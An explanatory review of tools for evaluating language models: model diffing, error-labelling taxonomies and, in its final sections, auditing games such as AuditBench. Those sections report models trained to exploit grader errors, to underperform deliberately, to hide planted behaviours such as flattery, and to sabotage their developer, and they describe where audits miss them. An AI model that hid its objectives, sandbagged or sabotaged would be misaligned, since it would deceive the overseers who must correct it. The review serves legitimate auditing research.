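*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for comparing a model before and after a deliberate change. The tool groups prompts on similar subjects into "contexts", and both versions of the model answer the same prompts. GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each version in one context and writes a statement about how they differ. The tool keeps other prompts from that context for testing.

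The judge, a model named Qwen3-next-80b, reads the statement, a held-out prompt and a single answer, then scores from 0 to 100 how likely the answer is to come from model 1. The researchers calculate the AUC, here the chance that a random answer from model 1 gets a higher score than a random answer from model 2. A statement is "validated" if its AUC is significantly above 0.5 after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all the statements for that set of prompts. The researchers also test the statement in other contexts to see how widely it applies.

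The researchers planted known differences by instructing one copy of a Gemini model to answer like a particular kind of person, such as "a believer in Hinduism" or someone "interested in acquiring power". They used 36 personas. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a statement related to one of the personas. The researchers left out the prompts about the planted persona itself, so the tool had to detect the Hindu persona, for example, from answers about topics like gun rights or music. That left 35 contexts, with one statement for each. They repeated the experiment four times.

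On average, 34.6 of 35 statements passed validation, with a mean AUC of 0.94. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked whether each statement named the planted persona. At least one did in every run, so Pope and colleagues count all 36 personas as recovered. On average, 65% of contexts produced a matching statement.

Requiring only one match in 35 is a standard that is easy to meet by chance. If the checking model wrongly marked 5% of non-matching statements as matches, and these errors were independent, 83% of runs would count as a recovery even if the tool had found nothing. The 65% average is much more convincing, because occasional errors couldn't produce it.

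Rates for individual personas varied widely around this average. The persona that wanted to influence the world appeared in 88% of contexts, while the one opposed to LGBTQ rights appeared in only 10%, probably because the model tended to avoid playing it. The rate was above 50% for 28 of the 36 personas.

People don't always agree on what counts as a match. Two of the researchers labelled 60 statements and agreed on 77%, with a kappa of 0.55. The checking model agreed with one of them on 83% and with the other on 77%, about as often as they agreed with each other.

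The personas are also easier to find than many real changes would be. The researchers chose personas that show up in ordinary writing, and a direct instruction to play a character affects almost every answer. Gemma's assumption about gender, by contrast, came from training and hardly ever showed. The persona results suggest that the tool can describe a strong, widespread change, but they are little evidence that it can describe a weak or rare one.

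### Three modified models

Pope and colleagues then applied the tool to three real changes. They used persona statements, Wikipedia sentence openings from the BOLD dataset, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the number of statements the tool validated, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
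| Training Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts in Llama-3-8B | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Making Llama-2-7B forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The model trained on reasoning stayed on topic, worked step by step, and was more likely to call itself an AI and reject harmful ideas. The researchers had removed its separate reasoning text before the comparison so the judge couldn't use it to identify the model.

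Editing ten facts had stranger effects. The edits were meant to change only the answers to questions such as where the theatre director Abel Seyler lived when he died (changed to Tirana, the capital of Albania). But the edited model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. It also described actors as political prisoners and turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires. A conventional test, which compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each persona statement, would have missed these changes because its scores moved by only about 0.015 on average.

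Pope and colleagues suggest that the new answers caused the political drift, since Tirana and Tajikistan were among them. That seems likely, but they didn't test it. A researcher could repeat the ten edits with cities in South America and see whether the drift moves there too.

The model that had "forgotten" Harry Potter produced no validated statements on persona prompts in any run. On BOLD it more often left sentences unfinished or completed them vaguely or wrongly. The researchers take the result on persona prompts as a sign that the tool doesn't invent differences. It is good evidence that the validation step can reject everything, but it doesn't show that the models behave the same on such prompts. The AUC that a statement needs is roughly

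0.5 + z / √(3N),

where N is the number of answers judged and z depends on how strict the threshold is. With 400 answers and 135 statements, a single real difference needs an AUC of about 0.60. The validated differences on BOLD averaged only 0.59, so one isolated difference of that size on the persona prompts would have failed.

A proper negative control would run the tool on two sets of answers from the same model. Neither this study nor the one by Kempf and colleagues reports one. It would be cheap, since Pope and colleagues paid about nine cents per statement.

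### Working from token probabilities

All these tools need a judge because they compare free text. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) avoids the need for a judge by giving both models the same existing text and recording the probability that each assigns to every word. If the next word in the text is "tomorrow", and one model gives it a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.2, the first model predicted the word better.

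For each word, BehaviorBox combines the two models' probabilities for it with a list of 768 numbers that represents the word in context. The researchers increased the weight of the probabilities, which would otherwise have little influence among so many other numbers. A sparse autoencoder then finds groups of words that are used in similar ways and that one model predicts better. The researchers kept only groups with a large typical gap between the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled each group and checked its own labels, and the researchers corrected or discarded those that didn't fit.

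Llama 2's chat version predicted text worse than the base version overall, but better in 17 of 26 groups, including exclamation marks after emotional statements and "were" in phrases such as "if you were". Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size were almost equal overall, yet comparing them produced the most groups, many of which involved tabs and quotation marks.

Tjuatja and Neubig checked these findings mainly by inspecting them, but they also made eight predictions about text that the models write freely. For example, Llama-13B should use more tabs and fewer commas than OLMo-13B. They counted eight strings in 500 texts from each model. Six of the differences were significant in the predicted direction, and all six would remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for eight tests. However, the researchers had chosen strings that were easy to count, so the result may not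 extend to vaguer groups such as "words expressing challenges". The groups also changed when the researchers retrained the autoencoder with a different random seed.

BehaviorBox needs the probability of every word in a given text, which many commercial services don't provide. The differences it finds also tend to be in small details of writing. Similarly, when Kempf and colleagues looked for the points in an answer where the two Gemini versions' probabilities differed most, they found differences in how the versions format headings and equations, but nothing about behaviour more generally.

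### How far to trust the judge

Errors by the judge distort the results most when a behaviour is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 pairs contain dangerous advice, always from model B. The judge detects all 30 but also wrongly flags 48 harmless pairs, attributing dangerous advice to each model in 24 of them. In total, it picks B 54 times and A 24 times. The statement's measured accuracy is then 69% instead of 100%, and its measured frequency is 7.8% instead of 3%, although the judge was wrong about fewer than 5% of the pairs.

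Real LLM judges can be this inconsistent. When Kempf and colleagues investigated the gender assumption, two travel articles both recommended modest clothing "especially for women", but Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled only one of them as assuming a female reader.

The number of validated statements also depends on the judge. Pope and colleagues repeated their three comparisons with two other judges. The changes ranked in the same order with all three judges, from the reasoning training with the most validated statements to the Harry Potter model with the fewest. But for the model with ten edited facts, the average number of validated statements was 29 with the original judge and 14 and 17 with the others. A user can therefore trust the finding that one change was bigger than another more than the exact list of differences.

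Running the same judge model twice doesn't reveal whether it is biased or whether other judges would agree with it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and found that very consistent ones often strongly preferred the answer in a particular position. Raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance. Some judges' rankings changed by as many as 14 places between benchmarks, so a judge that scores well on one benchmark may not be good at a new task.

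Stronger judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed the weakest judge's verdict 32% of the time and stronger judges' verdicts 12% to 15% of the time. Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because of the shared errors described earlier. Estimates of a panel's accuracy from a formula that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine percentage points.

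Agreement with people is the more important test. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.28 and 0.34) and more strongly with each other. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini sorted answers into categories and flagged stereotypes. On 150 hand-labelled answers, it agreed with two human annotators nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Anyone who uses model diffing for an important decision should run a similar check on the statements that matter most, and include pairs where the judge saw no difference.

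### True statements that miss the cause

A perfect judge would still accept statements that distinguish the models without naming what changed. In the persona experiment, about a third of the validated statements didn't name the persona, yet their average AUC was 0.90. Most described something related but less specific. A user with a real model would see 35 validated statements and wouldn't know which third to ignore. The AUC helps somewhat, because statements that named the persona averaged 0.96.

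Pope and colleagues also caution that a validated statement may contain inaccurate clauses. Their tool rewards statements that combine several clues, because these make it easier to identify the model. The autoencoder's statement about Qwen is a likely example. It mentions connecting words and harmful actions, and the judge could have reached 91% accuracy from the harmful actions alone. A user can check such a statement by splitting it into clauses and having the judge test each one separately.

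Splitting doesn't help when two differences always occur together. The retrained Qwen's answers were about a seventh as long as the original's, so a judge could call them more "oversimplified" or "overconfident" just because they were short. The user could retest those statements on pairs of answers with similar lengths, or ask the original model for brief answers and compare those with the retrained model's. If "overconfident" no longer distinguishes the models, the judge was probably responding to length before.

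None of these scores account for differences that a tool fails to report. A tool that produced only the statement about tables would have 96.5% accuracy on Gemini, however many other changes it missed. Researchers can count misses only when they have a list of real differences, such as the planted personas or the ten findings of VibeCheck's human annotators. Someone comparing two commercial models has no such list, but could add an instruction to one of them, such as "recommend a particular brand when it is relevant", and check whether the tool reports the change on the prompts they plan to use. If it doesn't, the lack of other differences of that kind in its report is only weak evidence that there are none.

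## Sorting language model errors by cause

A developer with a single language model usually wants to know why it gets questions wrong, because different causes need different fixes. Suppose a question asks what three boxes of 12 pens cost in pence, at £2 a pen, and the model answers "72". It may have missed the words "in pence", or it may have processed them but left out the conversion. If it answers "7,200" and the answer key says 72, the error is in the benchmark. All three cases count equally as errors in an accuracy score.

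### From single errors to a taxonomy

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, describe a tool that uses one language model, the analyst, to label the wrong answers of others. The analyst receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. ErrorMap then takes these steps:

1. The analyst lists what a correct solution needs.
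2. It checks the wrong answer against each item and quotes the relevant words.
3. It picks the first major error and gives it a short label, because later steps often go wrong as a result of the first mistake.
4. It groups the labels from all the wrong answers into at most 25 categories, revising the categories after each batch.
5. It assigns every label to one category, then repeats the grouping inside each category, down to three levels.

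In one example, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had to find all positive integers a, b and c for which a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. It found 10, 10 and 1 in all three orders but gave only one order as its final answer. The analyst labelled the error "Incomplete solution set" and also noted that the model had stopped searching too early. That gap in the reasoning came first, but the answer was wrong only because of the missing orders, so identifying the "first major error" can still require judgement.

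The researchers built ErrorAtlas, a general taxonomy, by running ErrorMap on roughly a tenth of each model's errors, about 7,000 in total from 83 models on 35 datasets. This produced 17 categories. The six most common are listed below.

| Category | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% |
| Misinterpreted specification | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% |
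| Computation error | 8.5% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% |

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that omissions get too little research attention for how common they are. But how common each type of error is depends on the datasets. On three hard tests of knowledge and reasoning, 35% of errors were in logical reasoning and only 8% were omissions. The researchers also estimate that about 44% of the errors on these tests have little to do with reasoning. Half of these are computation errors, which they define to include "faulty derivations", so a slightly different definition would change the estimate a lot.

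None of the 17 categories covers faults in the benchmark. The analyst may leave the label blank if it finds no error. The researchers say this stage removes most answers wrongly counted as failures, but they don't report how many. One of their examples looks doubtful. Asked "what does tasmar contain", GPT-4o named the drug's active ingredient and explained its use. The reference answer also lists 13 inactive ingredients, such as talc, so ErrorMap recorded an omission. The question didn't ask for a full list, and many patients would have been satisfied with GPT-4o's answer.

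### How well the ErrorMap labels hold up

Most of the checks used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, as a judge. It accepted 91% of the analyst's diagnoses. Given an error's assigned category and a random other one, it picked the assigned category 92% of the time. The second test is easy because a random alternative usually fits the error poorly. If an error could be either "missing required element" or "incomplete reasoning", the judge would have to choose between those two only about one time in 16.

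The researchers also compared ErrorMap's results with a manual analysis of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and found similar shares for each type of error. But the shares can match even if the two analyses label individual answers differently.

In a harder test, the researchers reran the analyst with reworded prompts and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 45% of pairs, one label covered part of what the other covered, and in 30% the labels differed only in how specific they were. The other 25% named different errors. Only one of two different errors can be the first major one, so at least one label in each of these pairs would be wrong, or at least one in eight of all the labels compared. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that some of these differences may arise because an error can be named in many ways, which would lower that figure.

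They then rebuilt the taxonomy twice. With a larger sample and a reworded prompt, the new version matched 15 of the 17 categories, though some matches were loose, such as pairing "naming/symbol error" with "data retrieval or lookup error". With a smaller sample and a smaller model, it matched only about half and had no category for factual errors. Some of the original subcategories are also misplaced. For example, "Failure to Refuse Disallowed" comes under "Inappropriate Refusal", which is the opposite problem. A user can find mistakes like this by reading the taxonomy.

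### Searching for new failures

ErrorMap labels errors on existing benchmarks. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, describe a tool that writes new questions to find more failures. It starts with questions from a benchmark and builds a tree of new ones. A "macro" step moves to a topic that the search has not covered, and a "micro" step varies an existing question. To decide which question v to build on next, ProbeLLM calculates

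(share of follow-ups to v that the model failed) + β · √(ln N(u) / N(v)),

where N(v) is the number of times the search has tried v, N(u) is the same count for the question above it in the tree, and β is a weight. Suppose N(u) is 40 and β is 0.5. A question with six failures in ten tries scores 0.90, while one with a single failure in two tries scores 1.18. ProbeLLM would pick the second, because it has hardly explored it.

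In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and reference answers using web search and a Python program. It also judged the tested model's answers and described the error in each failure. ProbeLLM then turned each failed question and its error description into a vector and clustered the vectors. A language model named each cluster based on three typical failures and some borderline ones. Each borderline failure was paired with a similar question that the tested model had answered correctly, which should help keep the name from being too broad.

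Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 questions for each of five starting benchmarks, and the models failed between 31% and 90% of them. The search looks for questions that the model will fail, so these rates don't measure ordinary accuracy. The clustering also left between 32% and 51% of failures without a group across the five models for which the researchers report this.

Five annotators checked whether the clusters were coherent. They saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But a cluster can be coherent because its questions share a topic. The researchers define a failure mode by how the model fails, yet one cluster they highlight for GPT-5.2, "Hyperfine Splitting in EPR Spectroscopy", is named after a subject rather than a cause.

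### Whose fault is a failure?

ProbeLLM guards against wrong reference answers by asking only questions with definite answers and by letting the question writer check facts and calculations with tools. The annotators judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. They also agreed with the automatic judge every time on whether an answer matched the reference, but this agreement doesn't show that the reference is correct.

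The references have an error rate of 6.4%, and the questions with wrong references end up mostly among the model's failures. If that rate applies to all the questions, 64 in 1,000 have a wrong reference. GPT-5.2 failed 29% of its questions in a later comparison, or 290 in 1,000, so wrong references could account for at most 22% of its failures. For Llama 3.1 8B, which failed 80%, the limit is 8%. Wrong references therefore distort the diagnosis of strong models most. The search could make this worse, because it writes more variations on questions that the model is marked as failing.

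Failure rates also changed with the model that wrote the questions, which is another reason for caution. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote them instead of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the average failure rate rose from 31% to 56% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 32% to 46% for GPT-5.2. Huang and colleagues take the results as a sign that ProbeLLM works with different question writers, but the rates may have risen because Llama wrote more wrong reference answers. To find out, people would have to check each writer's reference answers separately, and check those for failures in particular, not just for random questions.

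*The Shared Word* (2026) shows a good way to handle correct answers that are missing from the answer key. The researchers gave models Dutch puzzles in which one word has to fit three clues, then sorted by hand some of the answers marked wrong. They labelled an answer "correct alternative" if it fit all the clues but wasn't in the key. Checking only a few models would have been unfair to the rest, but there were 18,866 different answers marked wrong. The researchers therefore reviewed every one that occurred at least six times, expanded the key and rescored all the models.

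Language models may attribute too few errors to flaws in the benchmark. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three researchers sorted 127 apparent errors made by models that answer questions about images. By majority vote, they attributed 15.7% of the errors to a bad or ambiguous annotation, while GPT-5.4 attributed 2.6% to this cause and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 10.5%. However, the models' percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 127, so they probably come from a larger set. If so, the real gap is smaller, because the researchers' sample deliberately included extra questions that one of the models had flagged.

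### Agreement between labellers

If two people can't agree on the label for an error, a tool's label can't be reliably judged right or wrong. Validators should therefore measure human agreement first and correct it for chance with kappa, as for error consistency. In *PragReST* (2026), three people labelled errors in understanding implied meaning without knowing which model had made them. The pair that agreed least gave the same label 80% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.55. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two labellers, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels.

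Agreement also depends on how exact the label has to be. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts studied failures in systems of several AI agents. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.72 when they named the component responsible and 0.64 when they named the step where the failure began.

Annotators often discuss their disagreements and then report a higher agreement rate. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators agreed on 71% of 21 cases from one dataset before they discussed the categories, and on 88% of cases overall afterwards. The discussion probably improved the labels, but the earlier figure better indicates how a newcomer would apply the same instructions, so a report should give both.

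Some researchers replace most human labeling with a vote among language models. For *ReCast* (2026), three models named the step that caused the failure in each of 1,496 failed agent runs. All three agreed on 51% of the runs, two of the three agreed on 23%, and people reviewed the remaining 26%. People should also check a sample of the unanimous labels, since different models often make the same mistakes.

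### Errors with a known cause

A validator can test a labelling tool without relying on agreement by planting errors. For example, they could take a correct solution, change 3 × 12 = 36 to 3 × 12 = 38, and carry the mistake through to the end. The tool should then label the changed step a "computation error".

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) uses such edits to test whether an LLM judge checks a model's reasoning or only its final answer. The researchers made four faulty copies of each of 720 correct solutions and kept the originals as negative controls. Two types of edit spoiled the reasoning but left the final answer correct, so a judge could reject those copies only by finding the fault in the reasoning. A third type changed only the final answer.

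A tool should also be tested on several types of error, or it could score well by always giving the same label. Even when the errors are planted, their labels need checking. For *FormalRx* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics into a language that computers can check, researchers generated errors in 28 categories. They inspected 200 by hand and found 196 correctly labelled. Most of the mislabelling was between neighbouring categories.

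For a tool like ErrorMap, the most useful negative control would be a correct answer paired with a wrong reference answer. The analyst should leave the label blank. If it labels an error instead, it would probably do the same when a real benchmark's reference answer is wrong.

### An audit of failure labels for agents

Agents, which act by calling software tools, can fail in more ways than models that only answer questions. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks and tools but presented the tools in different ways. For example, an agent might set the heating with a tool called "set_thermostat", or with a general tool called "execute" that takes the name of the operation as an input. Success rates ranged from zero to 97% depending on how the tools were presented.

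A program gave each failed episode the first label in this list whose rule applied.

| Failure mode | Rule |
|---|---|
| Livelock | The agent reaches the limit on turns |
| Transaction handle | It breaks a required sequence of opening, writing and committing |
| Rejected and stuck | The system rejects a call, and the agent completes too few actions |
| Wrong class | It uses a tool from the wrong group |
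| Under-execution | It completes too few actions, with no rejected call |
| Over-execution | It completes too many actions |
| Wrong arguments | It takes the right actions with a wrong value |

Rules like these always give the same label to the same episode, so rerunning them doesn't test whether the label is right. Their order also affects the label. When an agent's calls keep failing until it runs out of turns, the rules label the episode "livelock", although "rejected and stuck" would describe it just as well.

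To audit the labels, the researchers sampled 150 failed episodes and had three language models each choose one of the seven modes for every episode. The researchers hid from them which model had produced the episode, the tool presentation, the outcome, the rule's label and the program's error flags. At least two of the three agreed on 88% of the episodes. Among the agreed episodes to which the rule had assigned one of five modes, the majority choice matched the rule's label 77% of the time.

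None of the three labellers chose the other two modes, "transaction handle" and "rejected and stuck", which the rules had assigned to 45 of the 150 episodes. Both modes are defined by the flags they couldn't see, so the audit can't confirm or refute those 45 labels. Overall, it confirmed between 67 and 81 of the 150 labels, or about half.

The labellers were language models, and two of the three came from the Qwen family, so they may make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues state that this is not human validation. They use the labels only to compare how often each mode occurs, not to interpret single episodes. That is sensible, but a rule that regularly mislabels one model's failures would distort the comparison too.

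### From an agreed label to a cause

Even when people or models agree perfectly on a label, their agreement shows only that they interpret it the same way. The label "over-execution" describes what an agent did but doesn't explain why. Two annotators might both call the answer "72" a unit conversion error, although neither can tell whether the words "in pence" affected the model's answer.

A better test is to remove the suspected cause and run the model again. If adding "Remember to answer in pence" to the end of the question makes the model answer "7,200", but adding an unrelated reminder of the same length doesn't, the model had probably overlooked the unit. Retraining can also test a cause, but accuracy can improve even when the diagnosis is wrong.

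Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test on rejected calls. When an agent called a tool in the wrong form but its intention was clear, the system carried out the action instead of rejecting the call. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had succeeded on 77% of tasks with the original tools and 7% with all the tools in each subject area merged into one. The more lenient system raised its success with the merged tools by 69 points, almost to the original level, so the form of the calls had caused nearly all of the loss. Most of the episodes recovered in these tests had the label "rejected and stuck", so some of the best evidence about cause concerns a mode that the labellers never chose.

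The same change hardly helped Gemma-4-12B, which had failed every task with the merged tools. A developer who saw only the two models' success rates might have tried the same fix for both.

Tests like this can also separate causes in questions about long documents, where a model may overlook the relevant passage or find it and still answer wrongly. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, compares a model's scores with no document, with the full document, with search results, and with only the relevant passages. The share of the possible benefit that the model gets from the full document is

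(score with full document − score with none) / (score with relevant passages − score with none).

If a model scores 50% with the full document, 10% with no document and 90% with just the relevant passages, the share is 0.5. The model loses half of the benefit when the evidence is part of a longer text. Xia cautions that the share describes performance over a set of questions and doesn't identify what caused any one answer. To explain a single error, a developer would have to vary that question and run each version several times, because the model might have answered differently by chance.

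## Measuring whether a tool helps an investigator find a hidden behaviour

A tool can produce correct evidence without helping the person who uses it. Feature attributions, for example, can contain information about a fault without people noticing it. To measure whether a tool helps, researchers can plant a behaviour in a model and give the model to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is, some with the tool and some without. They then compare how often each group names the behaviour.

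### From human teams to AI investigators

Researchers call this an auditing game. In a 2025 game at the AI company Anthropic, one group trained a language model to exploit errors in the automatic grader that scores answers during training, and to hide this objective. Four human teams then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. In another 2025 game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

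Three successes out of four show that an audit can work, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. More games would narrow that interval, but Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) explains why they are hard to arrange: people who know the answer can't play the same game again, auditors differ in skill, and there are too few experts for statistically meaningful results. Comparing two tools would require many teams for each.

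Anthropic therefore replaced the people with AI agents, which can start the same game afresh any number of times. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to finding the objective.

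Agents are imperfect substitutes for people because they sometimes lose track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't. A tool that helps an agent may therefore not help a human auditor as much.

### How AuditBench works

Testing a tool on one model with one hidden objective can't show whether the tool works in general. AuditBench therefore has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

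Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on example conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaves this way. They also trained each model not to admit its behaviour, using one of two methods, one of which worked better than the other. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method, which gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

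The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and it is told that the model it is investigating has a planted behaviour. It can always chat with that model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it narrows its findings to at most ten guesses. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then decides whether any guess captures the planted behaviour. Vague guesses are not supposed to count.

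Each configuration gets 16 runs on every model, or 896 runs in total. Its success rate is the share of these runs with at least one correct guess.

### Success with and without tools

These are the success rates for some of the configurations in the latest version of the paper.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Best tool, in which a helper model writes many inputs | 58.0% |
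| Two other tools with a helper model | 53.2% and 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools each use a second language model to write up to 100 varied inputs, then run the tested model on all of them and return the results to the investigator. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same tools were no better than plain chat. All three are black-box tools, but they need more control over the tested model's input than most commercial services offer.

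If the runs were independent, the standard error of a difference between two configurations would be about 2.3 percentage points, so the best tool's lead of 22.5 points is clearly not due to chance. But 16 runs on one model provide less evidence about how a tool would do on a new behaviour than runs on 16 different models would. The results therefore give a precise estimate of how well a tool works on these 14 behaviours, but a much less precise one of how well it would work on others.

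The success rate also varied widely between kinds of model. Averaged across all the configurations, it was 51.3% on the easiest kind, which learned the behaviour from documents and had the less effective training against admitting it. It was 22.2% on the hardest kind, which learned from conversations and had the more effective training. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models, and nine of the 12 did worse.

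The best tool's average is high because of its results on models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one kind of document-trained model and 82.6% on the other, which implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of model will most resemble those auditors face in future, so a buyer should ask for the separate figures.

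Tools also differ in which behaviours they help to find. Petri is an automated tester that holds long conversations with a model and summarises the most worrying ones. One planted behaviour was to agree with users even when they are wrong. Investigators with Petri's summaries found it in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for those with plain chat. Another was to withhold information from users who might harm animals, and Petri's summaries lowered successes on it from 60 to 37. An auditor could therefore benefit from running some investigations with Petri and some without, even though Petri lowered the average.

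Five of the tools read or alter the model's internal activity. On the easiest models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. They made little difference on models that were trained on conversations but had the same training against admitting the behaviour as the easiest models. When either kind of model had the more effective training against admitting it, the tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on average. Honesty steering, which alters the internal activity to make answers more honest, lowered the success rate overall. None of the five matched the best black-box tools, even on the models where they helped most.

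### Why good evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read all of a tool's outputs at once and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers added a second test because a tool's outputs can be relevant without being enough to identify the behaviour. A judge that knew the planted behaviour read individual outputs and decided whether each would help someone find it. Some tools did well on such tests but failed to raise the investigator's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

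Part of the gap is unsurprising, because recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than working out the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues describe three causes of the gap.

One cause is that the investigator hardly uses the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered the best tool without its helper model, the investigator never used the tool. Some behaviours in models trained on documents were easy to find with the helper model, but without it the investigator found them in only about 15% of runs.

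A tool can also distract the investigator from a better approach. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the model themselves about a third as often as those with plain chat. Half of the investigators with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as the idea that the model was trying to preserve itself. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which has little to do with most of the planted behaviours.

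The third cause is that the investigator sees the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly. Investigators mistook the growing enthusiasm for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and missed the planted behaviour.

A helper model deals with the first cause, clearer instructions or better filtering might reduce the second, and the third may require a more capable investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Because the success rate depends on the investigator as well as the tool, a company that plans to use a stronger agent or human auditors should repeat the test with them.

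### Keeping separate models for developing tools

Most tools have settings, such as how much of the output to filter out. Developers who choose the settings that work best on certain models can't use those models for a fair test, because the settings may not suit other models. Anthropic admitted to this problem in 2025, having developed its investigator agent on the same auditing game it used to test the agent.

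For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues sensibly set aside 12 models, covering six of the 14 behaviours, for developing tools, but the reported results seem to include these models. For example, the 64 runs on the animal welfare behaviour cover all four models that have it, two of which were development models. Of the 56 models, 24 have one of the six behaviours used in development.

One of the two case studies also comes from a development model, which was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with plain chat and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder applied to the model's internal activity. On its own, this difference has a p-value of about 0.015, but chance could produce several differences this large among the 672 pairs of a tool and a model. With each of two of the black-box tools that use a helper model, the investigator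 succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, and that improvement over plain chat would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 672 tests.

The overlap probably doesn't explain why black-box tools did best. The paper describes searching for the best settings only for tools that use the model's internals, so any unfair advantage should have gone mainly to those tools. Still, it would be better to report the average for the other eight behaviours separately.

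### Ten guesses and no models without a behaviour

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, the investigator knows this, and wrong guesses aren't penalised, so the success rate doesn't measure false alarms. An investigator who submitted the same 10 of the 14 behaviours every time, without looking at the model, would score 10/14 (71%), which is higher than the best tool's score.

Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't have the list of behaviours, but some of them, such as flattery and self-promotion, are obvious guesses. The list is now public, so it may be in the training data of future investigators. A good baseline would be an investigator that makes ten guesses without access to the model, but none of the 13 configurations does this.

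Ten guesses also give the judge more chances to accept a wrong one, as with the 35 statements in the persona experiment. If the judge accepted each wrong guess with an independent 2% probability, about 18% of failed runs would count as successes. This would affect comparisons between tools less than the success rates themselves, since it would raise every tool's rate.

A later tool shows why leaving out false alarms matters. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a modified model describe its own behaviour. It needs access to the model's weights, so it isn't model-agnostic. Investigators with this tool succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs, against 53% with the next-best tool at the time. However, Shenoy and colleagues warn that their tool often reports behaviours the model doesn't have.

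*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) measured how often the add-on gave false reports on eight other models, one of which had no planted behaviour. The add-on worked almost perfectly on some models, but on two others at least 99% of its reports confidently described a behaviour that wasn't the planted one. Across all eight models, 59% of its reports were false in this way, compared with 29% for the paper's own method. AuditBench would give a tool the same score for one correct guess as for one correct guess and nine false ones.

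Another auditing game did include models without a planted behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The result is encouraging, but an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would have a one in four chance of flagging neither. The three saboteurs were also easier to catch than AuditBench's models, because they hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing.

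### Whether the planted behaviours are realistic

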